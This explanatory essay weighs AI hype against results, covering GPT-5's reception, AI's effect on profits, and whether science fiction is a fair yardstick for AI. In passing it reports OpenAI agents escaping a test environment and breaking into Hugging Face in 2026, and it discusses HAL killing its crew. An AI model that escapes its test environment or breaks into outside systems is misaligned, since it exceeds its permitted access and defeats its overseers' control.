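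William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Goldman that people were upset because each earlier version had been a massive jump and this one was "not noticeably better". OpenAI had already released much of the improvement in smaller steps, including the reasoning model o3 in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor add that hardly anyone had been using the reasoning models until the router greatly increased the number who did. They therefore consider GPT-5 a success and blame the hype for the disappointment. Altman had written two months earlier that people's expectations would rise and that AI's abilities would rise equally quickly, but at this launch expectations rose faster, partly because he had raised them.

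Marcus said that nobody with intellectual integrity could still believe that scaling alone, meaning larger models trained on more data with more computing power, would lead to AGI. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Goldman that the ability of single models was levelling off, but OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, saw no sign of diminishing returns.

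The pessimists who predicted that progress would stall were wrong. OpenAI's next generation of models could do far more than GPT-5, and nine months after GPT-5's launch one of the company's models disproved a conjecture that had stood since 1946. Marcus's own claim was narrower and may still be right. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most to recent progress, though he still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for research. If he is right about the algorithms, pure scaling did not produce the gains. People who concluded from their disappointment in GPT-5 that AI had peaked wrongly assumed that progress depended on one company's approach.

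### Profits

Claims that AI is transforming the economy have held up less well than claims about its abilities. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit. That share had not grown, although the programs Suleyman called "super smart" had become much smarter since he wrote.

The figure would stay flat even if the same companies gained more each year or competition forced firms to pass their savings on to customers. Still, nearly two-thirds of companies saw no gain, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a transformation has already happened.

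Narayanan's account of software engineering helps explain how AI can become more capable without raising companies' profits. Before AI, writing and correcting code was only about a third of an engineer's work. The rest consists of finding out what customers need, planning, testing, and taking responsibility for what the company releases. If AI did the coding instantly, the job would still take two-thirds as long, so engineers would work 1.5 times as fast, and a company that expected ten times would be disappointed. A mathematical proof needs hardly any of this other work, because it is finished as soon as a computer or a specialist has checked it. That is one reason AI could change mathematics within months while most companies' profits stayed the same.

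Demonstrations by AI companies deserve the same care. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt had grown to many thousands of lines. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the records of the run, so outsiders could not tell whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems online. Kapoor and his colleagues still accepted the demonstration as more evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

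### Questions of fact and questions of value

People on opposite sides of these disputes are often answering different questions. More evidence would help with only some of those questions.

| Question | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can a language model produce something new? | Fact | New proofs have settled it for mathematics; it is harder to test in fields where no program can check the answer |
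| Can people rely on a model without checking it? | Fact and value | Repeated trials can measure the errors; people still have to decide how many are too many |
| Will AI transform the economy within a few years? | Fact | Profits, wages and output over those years |
| Is a program that converses well intelligent? | Mostly the meaning of a word | No experiment, until both sides agree on what they mean |
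| May companies train models on people's work without asking? | Value and law | Courts and legislatures |
| Should machines make art and conversation? | Value | Nothing that a model can do |

Reliability is in both categories because the same error rate can be fine in one job and unacceptable in another. Someone who asks for twenty birthday present ideas loses nothing if three are absurd, but a nurse who asks for a drug dose needs the right one every time. Suleyman and Marcus could agree on how often a chatbot is wrong and still disagree about whether to be impressed, if one is thinking of gift ideas and the other of drug doses.

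Scalzi's comparison of AI to a chicken is rude, but it is mostly a factual claim, so evidence can count against it. AI has contributed to number theory, which no chicken has done. But a hen can walk around an unfamiliar yard and find food right away, while a household robot in an unfamiliar kitchen usually can't make toast.

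## Is science fiction a fair standard for judging AI?

Gary Marcus wants to hold AI to the standard of the *Star Trek* computer, and so treats that computer as something engineers promised and failed to deliver. Many writers and scholars of science fiction would object that a story is not a promise. But companies that sell AI often compare their products to these stories, and those that do have little reason to complain when customers make the same comparison.

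### What the writers were doing

In *The Left Hand of Darkness* (1969), Ursula K. Le Guin imagined a planet whose people are androgynous. In an introduction she added in 1976, she explained that she was neither predicting this nor recommending it. "Prediction is the business of prophets, clairvoyants, and futurologists," she wrote. She said a novelist invents a situation to describe people as they are now, and she called this a thought experiment, like the ones physicists use.

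Le Guin admitted that some writers do extrapolate, taking a trend of their own day, strengthening it for dramatic effect and extending it into the future. She compared them to a scientist who feeds mice large doses of a food additive to find out what small doses do to people over many years. The stories usually end in tyranny or extinction, just as the mice usually get cancer. If she is right, a gloomy film about AI is weak evidence about AI, because the same method would produce a gloomy film about almost anything.

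Her account fits her own novels better than it fits the whole genre. Arthur C. Clarke believed that he and other writers had brought space travel decades nearer by writing about it, and he and Stanley Kubrick consulted scientists about HAL and gave it a starting date. Critics who checked HAL against the computers of 1997 were treating the story much as its makers had. Rosie is mostly a joke about the maid a comfortable American family of 1962 might have wanted, and nobody consulted engineers about her in the same way.

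### A machine with a face

Film-makers have about two hours to tell a story, and they need a character whom the audience can love or fear. A program that wrongly turns down a loan application would not fill that role well. *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (Hermann, 2021) describes two plots that dominate films about AI. In one, a robot tries to become human, and in the other, a computer system tries to rule humanity. Actors play or voice the robots, so audiences watch a person suffer and naturally conclude that the machine has feelings.

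The fictional AIs that people know best are an even narrower selection. In 2019 the German Informatics Society asked a representative sample of Germans to name the best-known fictional AIs. The top answers included the Terminator, R2-D2, Data and KITT, the talking car from the series *Knight Rider*, all of them human-like or superhuman. Emilia Javorsky works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalls that every early article about the institute's work "had a Terminator in it".

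The genre as a whole is more varied. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) sorts 115 fictional AIs, with help from critics and writers, into four groups: human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles, and infrastructure. The researchers deliberately chose a diverse set, so the study does not show how common each group is, but it shows that comparing AI only with androids and tyrants leaves out most of what writers have imagined.

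Hermann thinks people lose the point of a story when they take its machines literally. She cites a reading of HAL as a picture of organisations that cannot admit their flaws and blame human error instead. Scientific American's technology column *How Well Do Movies Predict Our Tech Future?* takes the medical beds in the film *Elysium* (2013) literally, objecting that no bed could detect and cure cancer in seconds. That is true, but the film is about who gets treatment. Only the rich, who live on a space station, have the beds, and people on Earth die for lack of them.

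Her more serious charge is that the films distract people from harm that AI already does. She says governments and companies use it to score, manipulate, discriminate against, exploit and surveil people, and that badly paid workers label data for AI systems and screen violent material. Teresa Heffernan goes further in the subtitle of *Orga is not Mecha* (2023), where she says that literal readings of fiction are "damaging the world".

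There is little evidence that fear of an AI catastrophe distracts people from AI's present harms. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival worried more about catastrophe, but no less about present harms such as bias and false information. The experiments used headlines, and a lifetime of films could have a different effect.

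Hermann wrote that fictional machines with a will of their own hide the fact that real ones have no intentions. That claim has also become harder to maintain since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Her advice to look at the people behind the machine still applies, because people designed the test from which the agents escaped.

### Companies that brought up the films

Several companies have themselves compared their products with science fiction, so it is harder for them to call the comparison unreasonable when audiences make it. In 2013 Amit Singhal, who ran Google's search engine, said that its destiny was to become the *Star Trek* computer. Amazon executives have named the same computer as the inspiration for Alexa, and in January 2017 the company began letting owners of its Echo speakers wake them by saying "Computer", as the crew of the *Enterprise* does.

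On 13 May 2024, when OpenAI presented a new model that could hold a spoken conversation, Sam Altman posted the word "her" on X. He had already praised the film *Her* as prophetic about how people would use AI. Scarlett Johansson, who voices Samantha in the film, then said that she had turned down Altman's offer to voice ChatGPT, and that one of its voices sounded eerily like hers. OpenAI withdrew the voice, but said it belonged to another actress, hired before the company approached Johansson.

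These examples justify different amounts of criticism. Amazon invited people to talk to Alexa as they would to the ship's computer, so a customer who found that it understood only certain kinds of request had a fair complaint. Altman's post is harder to use against him, because it was one word and didn't specify which parts of the film he meant. He presumably meant the easy conversation and not the ending, in which Samantha leaves. Qualcomm set the clearest standard when it sponsored the prize for a working tricorder, because the rules turned the prop into a list of measurable requirements and everyone could see how far the winner fell short.

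### Devices that work on screen

*The Future Is Now* (Kirby, 2010) explains why a fictional device can be useful to people who want to build a real one. Inventors usually win support by showing a prototype, a first working version, but they don't yet have the money to build one. In a film, the device already works. Kirby calls such a device a diegetic prototype, from "diegesis", film scholars' word for the world inside a story. He told Cal Poly Magazine that such a device has to convince an audience that it can work, that people need it and that it is safe.

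The 1981 film *Threshold* covers all three points. A surgeon loses a patient whose body rejects a donated heart, which shows the audience why an artificial one is needed. He then implants one in a young woman and switches it on, and the audience hears a faint whirring. Her doctors assure her that she will be the same person, and she walks out of the hospital. Robert Jarvik designed the film's heart, modelling it on one he had invented. Surgeons in Utah implanted the real one in a patient, Barney Clark, in December 1982. Clark lived for 112 days, connected by hoses to a compressor that weighed about as much as two men.

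Kirby's best example from computing is *Minority Report* (2002), in which a detective moves files around a screen by waving his hands. John Underkoffler, an engineer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed the system as if he were going to sell it. He developed a language of gestures, based partly on sign language and air traffic signals, and trained the actors to use it. He even suggested a flaw that makes the machine look almost too sensitive. When the detective reaches out to shake someone's hand, the files slide into a corner of the screen. After the film came out, companies asked whether the system was real and whether they could pay him to build it. He founded a firm, Oblong Industries, and won a contract from the arms manufacturer Raytheon.

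Yet most office workers still use a mouse. Gesture control did best in video games, with Microsoft's Kinect, and a reviewer for *Wired* complained that nobody would want to wave their hands at work all day. The film could persuade investors that the system worked, but viewers didn't experience the strain of holding their arms up for eight hours. A diegetic prototype leaves out whatever would spoil the scene, which in Clark's case was the compressor. People who judge real AI by a film are therefore comparing it with a product whose drawbacks the director left out.

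The computer in *Star Trek* is a similar standard for talking machines, although its creators had no such product to sell. It answers correctly, the crew rely on it, and it seldom hurts anyone. HAL, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, fails on safety because it kills members of its crew.

### How much do builders take from fiction?

Kirby chose cases in which a film led to money, and he relies heavily on what the people involved told him. Such accounts can be wrong. According to a popular story, Martin Cooper, who led the development of the first hand-held mobile phone, got the idea from Captain Kirk's communicator. Cooper said in 2015 that the story was exaggerated. But Simon Lake, an American pioneer of the submarine, wrote that Jules Verne was "in a sense the director-general of my life", and he had no obvious reason to invent that.

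Patents give broader but less precise evidence of science fiction's influence. A search of Google Patents finds more than 3,000 documents that mention *Star Trek* and 75 that mention Isaac Asimov. A lawyer may have added a mention only to make an idea easier to grasp, and most inventors who owe something to a novel have no reason to say so. In one case, an American patent examiner treated a novel as a technical document, at first refusing Charles Hall a patent on the waterbed partly because Robert Heinlein had described one in *Stranger in a Strange Land* (1961).

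Researchers rarely cite science fiction. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) by Philipp Jordan and colleagues searched about 5,800 papers from the main conference on how people use computers and found references to science fiction in 83, or about 1.4%. Researchers may think about science fiction much more often than they mention it in papers.

*The Pygmalion effect in AI* (Tomás Mateo Sanguino, 2025) compares the growth of AI research, films about AI and AI regulation over time. It uses a Granger test, which checks whether earlier values in one series help to predict later values in another, and reports a strong interaction between research and films. This fits the idea that films inspire scientists, but scientists' successes also inspire films, and cheaper computers could have encouraged both. Together, the studies make it likely that fiction gives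 some builders a goal, but they do not show that AI would look very different without fiction.

### Do the builders misread the stories?

Jill Lepore, a Harvard historian, thinks technology leaders have read plenty of science fiction and misunderstood it. Her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026) describes a long-standing fantasy in which corporate-owned machines replace governments that citizens have consented to. In the Scientific American interview *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she says fiction nearly always portrays such a state as a nightmare, yet the industry is building it.

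She borrows part of her argument from Ted Chiang. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, people tell a machine to make as many paper clips as possible, and it kills them because they are in the way. Chiang argued that modern corporations pursue a single goal just as ruthlessly. On this view, executives who fear such a machine fear something that behaves like their own companies.

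Lepore also says that these men prefer Heinlein and Asimov to Octavia Butler, Le Guin and Chiang. This is the weakest part of her case. She calls the writers they like libertarian, which suits Heinlein but hardly Asimov, a lifelong liberal Democrat. Elon Musk also likes Iain M. Banks, a Scottish socialist, and named SpaceX's landing platforms after spaceships in his novels. That does support her broader claim that people can love a story and ignore its politics.

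Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are a clearer case of misreading. They require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order. Dozens of patents mention the laws, mostly in earnest, although many of Asimov's stories are about how they go wrong. Hermann points out that Asimov needed the laws to fail because their failures gave him his plots.

Ed Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, is more interested in how the stories affect politics. Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, finds it hard to understand how anyone could see *The Terminator*, or even *Her*, as something to aspire to. He thinks industry leaders contradict themselves when they say that AI is extremely dangerous and that they must be the ones to build it, as fast as possible. If the public accepts that a powerful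 new being is coming whatever anyone does, only its makers seem able to control it. Finn argues that human choices make AI seem inevitable, so governments are free to choose differently.

This is a good reason to distrust the word "inevitable", but it doesn't show that the danger is fictional. Finn's column begins with the real break-ins of 2026. Like Melanie Mitchell, he thinks that the stories about AI in models' training text influence how the models behave. Anthropic has begun to use this influence by training some models on stories in which an AI gives sound advice in difficult situations. If that works, fiction will be one cause of what AI does, as well as something to compare it with.

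### Forecast, specification or warning

A story can be a good standard of one kind but not of another, so it helps to decide how to read the story before judging AI by it.

| Read as | Fair question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Did the writer mean to predict, and were the date and the mechanism right? | HAL, due in 1997 |
| Specification | Does the product do what the fictional device does, if its seller invited the comparison? | Alexa and the *Star Trek* computer |
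| Warning | Are the causes in the story present, and do they lead to the harm it describes? | HAL's conflicting orders |

Le Guin's objection applies to the first reading but hardly to the others. A customer who expects Alexa to understand ordinary questions because Amazon said *Star Trek* inspired it is not accusing anyone of a failed prediction. A specification doesn't have to explain how to build the device, either. The *Star Trek* computer shows engineers what users want and almost nothing about how to provide it, so it can still be a useful target sixty years later.

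Warnings need the most careful handling, because a warning that people heed will look like a false forecast. Kirby told the Walker Art Center in Minneapolis that scientists help to make some disaster films as warnings. He compared them to the ghost who shows Scrooge a grim Christmas that will come unless he changes.

Defenders of fiction can point to warnings that came true, possibly including HAL's disobedience, but one match proves little, since writers have imagined so many disasters that a few were bound to resemble the truth. A warning deserves more credit if the writer also got the causes right. Octavia Butler thought writers could do this by studying history. In a review of Lepore's book, Joanna Kavenna quotes Butler's remark that foretelling the future without studying history is like "trying to learn to read without bothering to learn the alphabet".

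### "The Machine Stops" under all three

Lepore counts E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) among the stories she finds "terrifyingly prescient". People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, music, clothes and conversation at the touch of a button. Vashti, who lectures from her armchair, knows several thousand people but dislikes meeting them in person. Her son Kuno wants to see her face to face and to visit the surface of the Earth. When the Machine breaks down, nobody can repair it, and the underground civilisation dies.

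**As a forecast**, the story is mixed. Forster foresaw video calls, remote lectures and people with thousands of acquaintances they never meet, all before regular radio broadcasts existed. But he gave no date, and he imagined a single machine with speaking tubes and pneumatic post that neither converses nor reasons, so he did not foresee AI in today's sense. He also expected instant communication to almost end travel, but airports are crowded even though people now have video calls.

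As a specification, "The Machine Stops" is easy to meet. Vashti waits fifteen seconds for her son's face to appear, and the image loses the finer shades of his expression. A cheap phone does better on both counts. Food and clothes can also be delivered, although this depends on warehouse workers and drivers, whom Forster's Machine has replaced. Today's technology would score very well against the story's list of features, but that score would be little help in judging whether people should want the technology.

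"The Machine Stops" is at its best as a warning, because Forster explains step by step how the collapse happens. People stop using their bodies, and Kuno has to practise walking in secret. Each engineer understands one part of the Machine and nobody understands the whole. When the music becomes faulty, Vashti complains to a committee, which promises to forward her complaint, and she eventually stops noticing the noise. By the time the beds fail to appear, the apparatus that mends the Machine is broken too.

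Lepore connects Forster's story with data centres and thinks natural limits stop machines from growing for ever. Forster says that people have exploited nature too far, but the Machine stops because they have forgotten how to maintain it. Lepore also says in the interview that everybody dies, but Kuno has seen people living on the surface.

Some of the causes of the collapse in Forster's story exist today. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Most services recovered within days because technicians knew what was wrong and could restart the machines by hand. Forster warns about a society that no longer has such technicians. Many Americans already fear that AI will make people lose their skills. A company could test how far the warning applies to it by switching off its AI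 for a day and seeing what its staff can still do.
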